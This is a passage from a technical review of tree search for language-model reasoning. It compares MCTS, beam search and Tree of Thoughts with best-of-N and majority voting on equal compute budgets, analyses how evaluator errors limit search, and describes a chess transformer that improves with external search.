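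where $\delta$ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. More simulations shrink the second term but not the first. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, for example, the estimate can stay wrong by 0.05 however long the search runs. In RAP, where the simulator is a language model too, the search can even converge on a good plan for blocks that don't exist.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit of many simulations, which practical systems don't come near. In artificial two-player games with $B$ moves per position and a depth of $D$, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that UCT needed on the order of $B^{D/2}$ simulations to find the right move. At that rate, a problem with five options at each of ten steps would need about 3,100 simulations. Reasoning problems may behave differently from these games, but typical settings for mathematics allow only 16 to 128 rollouts.

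### A problem with ten steps

Proposals and scores each limit a search, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, only one step is right at each point, and the policy model proposes it with probability 0.2. A single chain then succeeds with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about once in ten million tries.

If the program samples five proposals at each step, the right one is among them with probability $1-0.8^5=0.672$. A perfect evaluator keeps it whenever it appears, so the search succeeds with probability $0.672^{10}$, or about 1.9%. Five separate chains also contain fifty steps in total, but the chance that any of them succeeds is only about one in two million.

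If the evaluator keeps the right step only 90% of the time, the probability that it does so ten times in a row is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The search's chance of success then drops to about 0.7%.

| Proposals per step | Success with a perfect evaluator | Success if the evaluator keeps the right step 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 32% | 11% |
| 20 | 89% | 31% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 35% |

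More proposals can make up for a model that seldom finds the right step, but they can't raise the last column above 35%. That limit falls as solutions get longer, and would be 12% with twenty steps instead of ten.

Search also magnifies differences between policy models. With five proposals and a perfect evaluator, a model that finds the right step with a probability of 0.2 succeeds 1.9% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.4 succeeds 45% of the time. If the probability is zero at any step, perhaps because that step requires a fact the model never learned, the search always fails. An outside program can combine the model's proposals in ways that a single chain almost never would, but it can't supply a step the model never proposes.

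All these figures assume that the proposals at a step are independent and that the evaluator's errors at different steps are too. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. In an extreme case, the model might always propose the right step at a fifth of the points it meets and never at the others. Its average chance of proposing the right step would still be 0.2, but five proposals would be no better than one. Linked errors in the evaluator can instead make the success rate higher than these figures. If the evaluator kept every right step on 90% of problems and none on the rest, it would cut the success rate by only a tenth.

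The fixed budget of five proposals per step is also wasteful. A controller that stays at a step until the right proposal appears needs five on average, or fifty for the whole problem. With a perfect evaluator, it succeeds about 56% of the time if it can divide fifty proposals freely among the steps, compared with 1.9% if it must use five on each.

Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, analyse a problem with the same structure, in which each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$. A program that can return to its last good node needs $n/p$ attempts on average to complete all $n$ steps. If it cannot return, the number grows exponentially with $n$.

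They then prove that, in the general case, a program that has the exact average number of further attempts each node needs never has to keep more than the best node so far and the newest one. It tries continuations of the best node until one of them is better, then moves there permanently. The record of this search is a single path with dead ends branching off it, which they call a caterpillar. A program therefore needs to keep the older branches of a tree only because its scores may be wrong.

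The tested version needs this safeguard because its scores come from GPT-4. It can return to any earlier node but strongly favors those that look closest to a solution. On 100 hard instances of the Game of 24, it solved 81% in at least one of two runs, using about 15,300 tokens per game. *Tree of Thoughts* solved 74% with about 19,200.

### When more samples lower accuracy

In the ten-step example, the evaluator sometimes rejected right steps but never approved a wrong solution. Approving wrong solutions has different consequences. With a reliable check on finished answers, a program could keep generating solutions until one passed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that this is part of the appeal of resampling, but that unit tests and language models used as judges let some wrong solutions pass.

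Suppose that a check passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, and that the program returns the first solution to pass. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 95% of the returned answers are correct. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, only 17% are:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.05}=0.17.$$

A larger budget doesn't change either percentage. It mainly adds answers to hard problems that a smaller budget would have left unanswered, and most of those answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the program should stop early.

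Accuracy can also fall outright when the program returns the solution with the highest score. Imagine that 20% of a model's solutions are correct, 79% are wrong and score lower, and 1% are wrong in a way that the evaluator scores above everything else. The program returns a correct solution only if it has sampled at least one of them and none of the overrated kind, which happens with a probability of

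$$0.99^N-0.79^N.$$

This is 20% for one sample and 81% for ten. It peaks at about 83% for fourteen samples, then falls to 37% for a hundred and 5% for three hundred. After the peak, the samples very likely already include a correct solution, so each new sample adds little to that chance but is another opportunity for an overrated wrong one to appear. A tree search compares scores after every step, so it has many more opportunities to pick something overrated. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained evaluators overrate wrong steps and how much this reduces accuracy at large budgets.

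### What backtracking can repair

Rohatgi and colleagues ask what a program can achieve when its step scores are all slightly wrong. They want it to produce correct solutions in the same proportions as the model would if it generated complete answers and discarded the wrong ones. With exact average values, the program can do this simply by picking each next step with probability proportional to the model's own probability for the step times the score of the resulting node.

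When the evaluator's values are inexact, small errors accumulate. In one of the paper's examples, a text consists of the letters a, b and c, and any text containing c is wrong. The evaluator recognises c perfectly but slightly overrates every text that ends in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the program chooses a over b 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This would be unnoticeable in ten letters, but 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, when chance variation is only about 50 either way. The texts would all still be correct, but less varied. In a second example, the score lags one step behind, so it can't help choose the next step but can reveal that the previous one was bad. This is useful only to a program that can go back.

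The VGB algorithm moves randomly either back to the parent node or on to a child. The weight for returning to the parent is the current node's score, and the weight for each child is the model's probability for that step times the child's score. If the scores are exact, the children's weights add up to the current node's score, so VGB returns to the parent in half of its moves. If a node has a score of 0.6 but its children average only 0.1, VGB returns with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%.

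Rohatgi and colleagues prove a strong guarantee for this method when the program can check finished solutions exactly and every other score is within a constant factor of the true average value. Errors in those other scores then affect how long the search takes, but not the proportions in which it produces correct solutions. The total work grows at most with about the cube of the solution's length, whereas generating whole answers and discarding the wrong ones can take exponentially long.

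The second condition fails if even one node that can still lead to a solution gets a score of zero, because zero is not within any constant factor of the true value. GPT-4 made such mistakes in the crosswords of Yao and colleagues when it wrongly rated nodes "impossible". The condition also requires a nearly hopeless node to get a score close to zero.

A second theorem assumes only that the scores are accurate on average over the correct solutions, and it doesn't require an exact final check. Its guarantee is weaker, namely that the program will give most correct solutions a probability not too far below the proper one. Best-of-N can then choose among the program's outputs. The bound on the running time grows with the fifth power of the length.

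Some natural-seeming conditions are too weak to support any efficient algorithm. One is that each score lies within a fixed distance, such as 0.1, of the true value. In the ten-step problem, the model's chance of finishing correctly after eight right steps is still only $0.2^2=0.04$. An evaluator that scored every node up to that point as zero would always be within 0.1 of the average value, but would give the program no guidance for eight of the ten steps. The published accuracy of the ReST-MCTS* value model is a measurement of this type, although its targets are not probabilities.

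Azarmehr and colleagues reach a compatible result for scores that estimate the remaining number of attempts. If the errors are random and each query returns a fresh estimate, the program can average several estimates and solve the problem in a reasonable number of steps. If the errors are fixed in the worst possible way, even a small percentage error can make the search exponentially long. When a solution is 1,000 attempts away, one wrong step changes the distance so little that an error of a few percent can hide the change, and the program may have to explore every branch near the root.

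### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists usually want a search algorithm to be sound, meaning that every solution it returns is valid, and complete, meaning that it is certain to find a solution whenever one exists. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, examined a range of planning methods based on language models, including *Tree of Thoughts* and RAP, and found that none had both properties. A search is no longer sound if the model that generates the next states can generate invalid ones, and it is no longer complete if the number of branches, nodes or rollouts is limited.

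An exact check at the end would restore soundness. But Katz and colleagues argue that if code can check the steps of a problem, it may also be able to generate them, which would remove the need to call a language model at every node. They prompted GPT-4 to write two Python functions for each type of problem. The successor function lists every state one legal step away, and the goal test checks whether a state is a solution. A person checked the code and sent errors back to the model. An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search then ran without the model. If both functions are correct, the system is as sound and complete as the search algorithm.

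For example, one successor function for the Game of 24 subtracts only the smaller number from the larger. Any route through a negative number has an equivalent without one, so a reader can work out that the function loses no solutions, even though it seems to leave out some legal moves. Nobody can inspect the same rule in GPT-4's weights in this way.

The code solved every problem in four collections. For the Game of 24, it solved 1,361 of 1,362 games and correctly reported that the remaining one had no solution. All the games together took between 1.9 and 6.8 seconds, depending on which of five versions of the code ran, while a single call to GPT-4 took about seven seconds. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions, the code answered all 4,000 correctly with valid proofs, while RAP had reached 94.2% correct answers and 78.8% correct proofs.

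Katz and colleagues also compared the number of calls to a language model for each whole collection:

| Collection | Code written once | *Tree of Thoughts* | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (1,362 games) | 2.2 | 102,000 | 245,000 |
| Small crosswords (20) | 3.8 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Blocksworld (502 puzzles) | 3.8 | 201,000 | 482,000 |
| PrOntoQA (4,000 questions) | 2.6 | 600,000 | 1,440,000 |

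The first column gives averages measured over five attempts at writing the code. The other two are projections from common settings, such as five next steps per node and ten rollouts, so they show the scale of the difference rather than measured amounts.

Of the designs so far, this one comes closest to separating reasoning from the weights. The model's knowledge of the rules goes into readable code before the search starts, and everything after that happens outside the network. It works because these problems have short, exact rules and few states. The Blocksworld puzzles had only four or five blocks and at most 866 states each. Katz and colleagues say larger puzzles might need a scoring function to guide the search, though code could supply that too.

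The crosswords show a limit of the method. Katz and colleagues assumed that the program already had ten candidate answers for every clue, including the right one. It is easy to write code that fits words into a grid, but thinking of a word that matches a clue requires the vocabulary in the model's weights. *Tree of Thoughts* had to get its candidates from GPT-4, with no guarantee that they included the right one.

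Many tasks, such as Sharon's example of creative writing, have neither a list of legal steps nor an exact goal test. A story often counts as good if its quality score passes a threshold, but a model may score the same story differently each time. Using a classical planner for such a task would sacrifice the model's ability to produce open-ended text. Cao, Katz and colleagues acknowledge in *Automating Thought of Search* that most systems give up soundness for flexibility. Their own follow-up keeps the code but replaces its human checker with automatic feedback from unit tests, which people still have to write.

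*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tested planning programs written by language models and found that soundness was important for performance but completeness was not always necessary. A mathematics system can keep soundness without completeness by letting a language model propose the steps and returning only proofs that pass a proof checker. It may miss a proof that exists, but it won't return an invalid one as long as the checker is correct.

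## Experiments that compare tree search with simpler uses of the same computing budget

A tree search calls its language model far more often than a single chain of thought does, so measuring what the tree itself adds requires comparing it with majority voting or best-of-N on the same computing budget.

### *Tree of Thoughts* against a hundred chains

The best-known result in favour of tree search comes from the Game of 24. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games and compared their tree search with several simpler methods:

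| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Up to ten revisions of one answer, with feedback on whether it was correct | 27% |
| Tree search, keeping one node per level | 45% |
| 100 chains, counting a game as solved if any chain was correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping five nodes per level | 74% |

It is fairer to compare tree search's 74% with the 49% than with the 4% people usually quote, and this reduces its lead from 70 points to 25. The 49% counts a game as solved if any chain was correct. That would normally be unfair, because a program has no way to pick out the right answer. In the Game of 24, though, a few lines of code can check an equation, so a real system could use this method.

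The tree still solved at least 25 games on which all 100 chains failed, which is a large gap. If each chain had a 4% chance of solving each game, 100 chains would solve about 98% of the games, since $1-0.96^{100}=0.98$. They solved only half, so GPT-4's chains must have had almost no chance on many of the games.

It is less clear whether the two methods had the same budget. Yao and colleagues report about 5,500 generated tokens per game for the tree and 6,700 for the 100 chains, but a cost of $0.74 for the tree and $0.47 for the chains. These figures are inconsistent, because the tree also used fewer prompt tokens and so should have cost less at the same prices. Azarmehr and colleagues report about 19,200 tokens per game for *Tree of Thoughts*, so the 5,500 figure probably leaves something out. Going by the dollar amounts, one tree search cost as much as about 157 chains, and the extra 57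 chains would probably not have closed a gap of 25 points.

Tree search had less of an advantage on other tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence, and a second prompt rated the coherence of the result from 1 to 10. Tree search averaged 7.56 and a single chain 6.93, but writing a passage directly and revising it up to five times reached 7.67. On small crosswords, tree search got 60% of the words right, compared with 16% for a single chain, but Yao and colleagues didn't test more chains on that task.

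On 100 GSM8K word problems, accuracy rose from 86% with a chain to 90% with a tree. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, it rose from 82% to 83%. Yao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to StrategyQA mainly testing outside knowledge rather than reasoning.

### Retrying a program until it passes

Accuracy can keep rising with the number of attempts even without tree search. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30% with a million. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cite these figures in *AI Agents That Matter* to argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a complicated system.

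Kapoor and colleagues reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. One of them, LATS, runs a Monte Carlo tree search over possible programs. All three agents could run their code on example tests, so Kapoor and colleagues also tried some very simple strategies that used the same tests. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, if the program fails a test. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output a little more random each time.

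With GPT-4, the tree search method LATS solved 88.0% of the tasks at a total cost of $134.50. Warming solved 93.2% for $2.45, and plain retrying solved 92.0% for $2.51. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming.

Tree search had little room to improve results on HumanEval, because GPT-4 could solve most of the tasks within a few attempts and the tests caught most of the failures. Kapoor and colleagues say that planning and reflection might still help on harder programming tasks. They object that researchers had credited these techniques with gains without first trying the simple alternatives.

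### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Retrying works well when tests can identify the wrong programs. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) artificially set the evaluator's accuracy and measured how much its mistakes reduced each method's performance.

Their policy model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two collections of questions, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K. Three methods used its output:

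- Best-of-5, which Chen and colleagues call re-ranking, chose among five complete programs.
- Iterative correction took the best program and had the model revise it for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search built a program one clause or one line at a time. To score a step, it ran rollouts from there and took the highest score.

The artificial evaluator compared a program's output with the correct output. It then reported the true score with a set probability, and the reverse otherwise. At a probability of 0.9, for example, it reversed 10% of its scores at random.

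At settings of 0.8 and below, tree search did worse than both other methods. Its results rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake them. With no errors, tree search solved 76.2% of the Spider questions, compared with 71.0% for best-of-5. The figures were 29.3% and 27.0% on Bird, and 73.0% and 64.1% on GSM8K, although tree search ran on only 100 of the 500 GSM8K problems because it was so slow. Only the Spider difference was statistically significant.

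Even with perfectly accurate scores, the tree search sometimes went wrong early. Chen and colleagues looked at 25 Bird questions that iterative correction had solved and tree search had not. In 12 of them, the search had picked the wrong step from several with the same score. Such ties can happen before the search has found any correct program, when every step scores 0.

They then tested real language models as evaluators. They gave each model pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often it scored the correct one higher (guessing would give 50%).

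| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, after running the programs | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, after running the programs | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

In half of the 50 CodeLlama-13B mistakes examined on Bird, the model had preferred a query that wouldn't run. For the last two rows, ordinary code ran each program first, gave a score of 0 to any that crashed, and showed the model the output of the others. This raised accuracy on database queries by 23 to 30 points without changing the weights.

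Even with the better evaluators, tree search didn't solve more questions than best-of-5, and it took much longer. GPT-3.5-Turbo with program results had ranked 90.0% of the Spider pairs correctly. With that evaluator, tree search solved 66.0% of the questions and best-of-5 solved 67.0%. With a CodeLlama-13B model that Chen and colleagues had trained to judge programs, tree search solved 67.5% and best-of-5 solved 70.3%. On Bird, tree search with the trained evaluator took about 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for best-of-5. Across their experiments, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods.

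A real evaluator with 90% accuracy didn't help and an artificial one at 0.9 did, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose a correct program should score 1 and a wrong one 0, and the artificial evaluator reverses each score with probability 0.1. It then ranks the wrong program higher only if it reverses both scores, which happens in 1% of pairs, and it ties the two programs in another 18%. A real evaluator that ranks 90% of pairs correctly can get the order wrong in all of the other 10%.

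The artificial errors were also random, whereas a language model tends to repeat its mistakes. Chen and colleagues observed that once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search kept extending it and hardly explored anything else. They examined 28 Spider questions that best-of-5 had solved and tree search had not. In 17, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one, and in the other 11, the search had stopped before finding a correct program.

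### Evaluators in 2026

CodeLlama and the GPT models in these experiments date from 2023. Current models are much better at both writing and checking code, so the accuracy figures in the table are out of date. The results with artificial errors should stay relevant longer because they don't depend on any particular evaluator. They do still depend on CodeLlama as the policy model, and a stronger policy model makes fewer mistakes for an evaluator to catch.

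The usual tests of newer evaluators measure something else again. ProcessBench presents a solution to a mathematics problem and has the evaluator find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains the scoring, which combines the accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions with the accuracy $b$ on correct ones:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

An evaluator that approves everything has $a=0$ and scores 0. One that finds 60% of the first errors and clears 90% of the correct solutions scores 72%. PRMBench, another test, also requires the evaluator to find every later error. Both tests were still in use in November 2026, when *GPRM* (2026) used them to test a new process reward model (PRM).

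A good score on such a test doesn't guarantee good choices between solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats finding wrong steps and judging final answers as properties that need separate measurements. In *SAPO* (2026), the evaluators became steadily better at labelling steps as right or wrong over several rounds of training, but best-of-N results got worse when these evaluators chose the answer. The policy model had only half a billion parameters, so the effect may not be the same in larger systems.

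Standard tests of evaluators also use a fixed set of solutions, whereas a search keeps generating new ones and favours those with high scores, including any that the evaluator overrates. A developer therefore has to test an evaluator inside the search to find out whether it is good enough for tree search.

### Why early scores matter more to a tree

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports such a test on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The policy model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a seven-billion-parameter PRM from the same family scored its output. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the 23 sets and the number of tokens it generated, as a multiple of the number for best-of-8.

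| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search, keeping four nodes per level | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Greedy search, keeping one of six candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Majority vote over eight chains | 71.4% | 1 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

At least one of the eight chains was correct 79.8% of the time. Best-of-8 scored about seven points lower because the PRM sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a correct one.

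Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unexplored node anywhere in the tree. It did badly partly because it kept jumping between branches and reached a final answer on only about 53% of the problems. The small differences between the other methods are harder to interpret, because neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8.

MCTS has a low average because of one set of problems, MMLU_STEM, of which it solved only 31.7% while best-of-8 solved 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. MCTS also did better on two sets from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with 15 correct answers out of 60 against 9 for best-of-8. But MCTS generated eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8, which might also have done better with 88 samples instead of 8.

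The greedy search is the most efficient method in the table, generating about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 while being only a point less accurate. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 more than tripled its tokens but didn't improve its results. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling steps until any further increase in the PRM's score seems too small to justify more computation. It reached 71.4% at best, significantly below best-of-8, so searching for higher scores didn't produce more correct answers.

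They traced the problem to the scores of early steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounted for about 25% of the variation in correctness near the end and about 14% ten steps earlier. The scores were also less reliable on problems unlike the PRM's training data, which came from GSM8K and MATH.

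Best-of-8 generates eight complete solutions and compares only the scores of their last steps, where the PRM is most reliable. Beam search makes its first choice after one step, when the scores are least reliable, and can't return to a branch it has dropped. The version of MCTS in this experiment completed each partial solution and used only the final scores, which may be why it ranked highest among the tree methods.

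Some of the decline in correlation is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of success after the first step can't predict a mistake the model will make in the ninth. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the PRM scores early steps badly, but early scores are still a weak guide for the search.

All these results come from one policy model and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to produce similar results, but they didn't test any. A more accurate evaluator could change how the methods rank, as it did in the experiments with artificial errors.

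### A different selection rule

The controller can sometimes contribute to a tree search's poor results. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger budget could lower accuracy in an AlphaZero-style search with PUCT. Its alternative, ReSCALE, used the same language model and value model but distributed the visits differently.

| Task and search method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
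|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the budgets ranged from under 2,000 tokens to about 17,000. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in the failed searches, PUCT had sent most of the visits to a few steps. The program then favoured the step with the most visits, so an early preference could decide the outcome even if the search had barely tried the alternatives.

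ReSCALE replaces this rule at the root with Sequential Halving. Suppose the program has eight candidate steps and 24 simulations. It gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worst four. It gives the remaining four two simulations each and drops the worst two. The last two get four each, and the program chooses the better one. Every candidate is therefore tested at least once, and the last two, where the decision is close, get the most simulations each. ReSCALE also adds random noise, called Gumbel noise, to the choice of candidates.

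In a separate test with 50 simulations on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The weights were the same throughout, so changes to the outside program alone caused these differences. The evaluator still made errors, but the new rule made the search less likely to commit to an overrated step.

In the same experiment, both tree methods did better than best-of-32, even at the small budget of no more than 2,000 tokens. Best-of-32 reached 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on the Game of 24 with about 2,500. However, Ugadiarov and colleagues didn't run best-of-N at the larger budgets. Their language model was Llama2-7B, from 2023, with extra training on each task.

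Other controllers have trouble at small budgets or can't make use of large ones. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested two of them with small Llama models on Math500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. One of them, DPTS, is a form of MCTS that spreads its early tokens over many branches. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it failed to complete a solution on 74% of the problems when given 3,000 tokens per problem, and on 31% when given 10,000.

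SSDP, the second controller, merges branches that look alike and permanently deletes the unexplored steps of the branch it removes. It finished a solution on 67% of the problems within 3,000 tokens, but often ran out of branches after that. It used about 2,000 tokens on average whether its limit was 3,000 or 10,000.

### Branching only when necessary

A tree search can also save tokens by not branching at every step. Many steps in a mathematical solution are routine, such as adding two numbers, and generating three versions of them wastes tokens. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2026) added a check of whether the next step needs alternatives. If it doesn't, the program keeps a single continuation.

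The simplest form of the check prompts a language model to judge whether a step needs branching. Another form samples several next steps and continues without branching if at least half of them agree. If a search normally generates three candidates per step and eight steps out of ten are routine, the simplest form reduces the number of steps generated along one path from 30 to 14, because each routine step needs only one candidate. Li proves that this form never increases the number of calls to the policy model, though the check itself requires extra calls.

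With Qwen3-32B as the model, the simple check reduced tokens, calls and running time by roughly 77 to 85%. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Search and problems | One chain | Full tree | Tree with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tree of Thoughts*, GSM8K | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| *Tree of Thoughts*, Math500 | 79% | 87% | 86% |
| ReST-MCTS*, GSM8K | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| ReST-MCTS*, Math500 | 79% | 87% | 88% |

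Each figure comes from 100 problems, so one point is one problem. On GSM8K, the full tree had almost no room to improve on one chain. On Math500, it gained eight points. The search kept nearly all of that gain with about a fifth of the tokens, so most of the full tree's branches had contributed nothing.

The method's performance depends on the model that makes the check. When Llama-3-8B both wrote the steps and judged which ones were routine, the accuracy of *Tree of Thoughts* on Math500 fell from 39% to 27%, below the 34% of a single chain. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy recovered to 36%, but the savings in computation shrank to about 38%. The second, agreement-based form of the check sometimes increased the computation because a few problems led to extremely long solutions.

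Li compared the trees that used fewer tokens with full trees and single chains, but not with voting or best-of-N. The experiment therefore shows how to reduce the number of tokens a tree search uses, but not whether the remaining tokens would give better results in several independent chains.

### What a fair comparison has to count

Researchers often measure the computing budget by counting the tokens that the policy model generates. This count leaves out several other computing resources that tree search uses more heavily than simpler methods do.

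One is input. Suppose that a problem takes up 200 tokens and its solution consists of ten steps of 100 tokens each. A single chain reads 200 tokens and writes 1,000. If a program calls the model separately for every step and sends the whole solution so far each time, the model reads 6,500 tokens to write the same 1,000. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the cost of a task as

$$p_{\text{in}}\,x+p_{\text{out}}\,y,$$

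where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of input and output tokens and the two $p$'s are their prices. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the separate calls make this solution 2.2 times as expensive. Software that stores the text it has already processed can avoid much of this extra work.

The evaluator also uses compute, and a tree search usually calls it at every step. If the evaluator is as large as the policy model, as in the experiments of Cinquin and colleagues, leaving its compute out of the comparison favours tree search. Training an evaluator takes more compute, but a developer does this only once and can use the evaluator on many problems.

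Methods with the same computing budget can take different amounts of time, because a computer can generate a hundred independent chains in parallel, while a tree search has to finish scoring one round before it starts the next. *AI Agent Systems* recommends reporting the times of the slowest runs as well as the typical time, along with the number of tool calls, retries and backtracking steps.

Kapoor and colleagues add that the right unit of comparison depends on the question. A company choosing a system should compare prices in dollars, while a researcher who wants to know why one method works better should compare computation, since prices change and differ between providers. In either case, the simpler method should have access to the same tests and evaluator as the tree search.

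### Equal budgets in 2026

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, came closer to these conditions than most earlier work. They gave every method the same limit of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem and used the same PRM to choose the final answer. Their problems came from the hardest level of MATH500 and from AIME 2024 and 2025. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy model, the results were:

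| Problems and method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, independent solutions | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| MATH500, MCTS | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| MATH500, budget-guided MCTS | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| AIME, independent solutions | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| AIME, MCTS | 3.9% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| AIME, budget-guided MCTS | 7.2% | 8.3% | 10.6% |

Ordinary MCTS scored lower than independent solutions on MATH500 at every budget, but higher on AIME at budgets of 20,000 tokens or more. This fits the idea that a tree is most useful when complete solutions rarely succeed. However, the AIME results cover only 60 problems, so its 3.3-point lead at the largest budget is a difference of two problems.

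The budget-guided version multiplies the bonus for seldom-tried steps by the fraction of the token budget that is left. It also adds a growing reward for deeper nodes, which pushes the program to finish its best solutions instead of opening new branches. This version did best on average on both sets of problems, although on MATH500 it did slightly worse with 30,000 tokens than with 20,000.

The limit covered only the tokens the policy model generated for new nodes. The tree methods also called the PRM after each step, so they probably used more total compute than the independent solutions did.

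Miyamoto and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, but with its reasoning mode switched off, because long chains of reasoning would have used up much of the budget. Reasoning models could change the comparison considerably. If one chain takes 10,000 tokens, a budget of 30,000 allows only three chains, and a tree built from steps of that length would have hardly any branches. A reasoning model can also correct some of its own early mistakes, which leaves fewer for a tree search to catch. None of these experiments tested whether tree search still improves on independent chains when a reasoning model has the same budget for both.

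## Experiments that place the search outside or inside the network

A reasoning model already searches in the text it writes, so putting a tree search around it mixes internal and external search. The two are easier to study separately in board games. Schultz and colleagues built each kind of search on the same transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### One network for rules, policy and values

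The multi-action-value (MAV) model has 2.7 billion parameters. It started from random weights and learned only from text about chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and the board game Hex. Its input describes a position square by square and names a move. In a single call, the model writes out the position after that move, lists the legal moves from there with a value for each, and names the best one.

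The controller uses the values both as the evaluator's scores and to calculate the prior $P$ for its selection rule. To calculate $P$, it turns the values of the five best moves into probabilities, then mixes in a small probability for every legal move. A single piece of output supplies the rules, the policy and the evaluation.

Each value is an estimated chance of winning. The training targets came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that measures an advantage $c$ in hundredths of a pawn. Schultz and colleagues converted this into a percentage:

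$$\text{chance of winning}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}.$$

A lead of one pawn, for example, gives a 59% chance of winning. Each of 64 percentage ranges has its own token, so the model predicts a value in the same way as it predicts a word. The program can use the most probable range or average over all 64. Averaging raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2,875 to 2,923 without changing the weights.

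The model follows the rules of chess almost perfectly. On positions from chess puzzles, its move was legal 99.9% of the time. On randomly generated positions that never occur in normal play, its move was legal and it updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time. It can't have played whole games from memorised positions, because almost none of the positions in its games between moves 20 and 50 were in its training data.

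Ordinary code still reads the model's output and rejects any node whose text has the wrong format. But like the code in RAP, it can't detect an incorrect position that is formatted correctly.

### External search in chess

Each simulation in the external search is one cycle of MCTS and takes at most one model call. The weights were the same in every row of this table:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo | Average time per search |
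|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

Searching with 100 simulations added 65 points, which corresponds to scoring about 59% against the version without search. Searching with 2,000 simulations added 286 points, which corresponds to about 84%. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added roughly 50 points.

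The absolute ratings are less certain than the order of the rows. Schultz and colleagues estimated them from games that included Stockfish at various strengths, and Stockfish's ratings came from blitz, a fast form of chess. They warn that the search versions' ratings are inaccurate because these versions could not play at blitz speed. With 2,000 simulations, the model took about 12 minutes per move, while Stockfish had two seconds.

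External search also helped in the other games, though in Hex a game engine supplied the rules because the model had too little training in tracking the board. The same controller can therefore use rules from the model's weights or from ordinary code.

### Internal search in a single call

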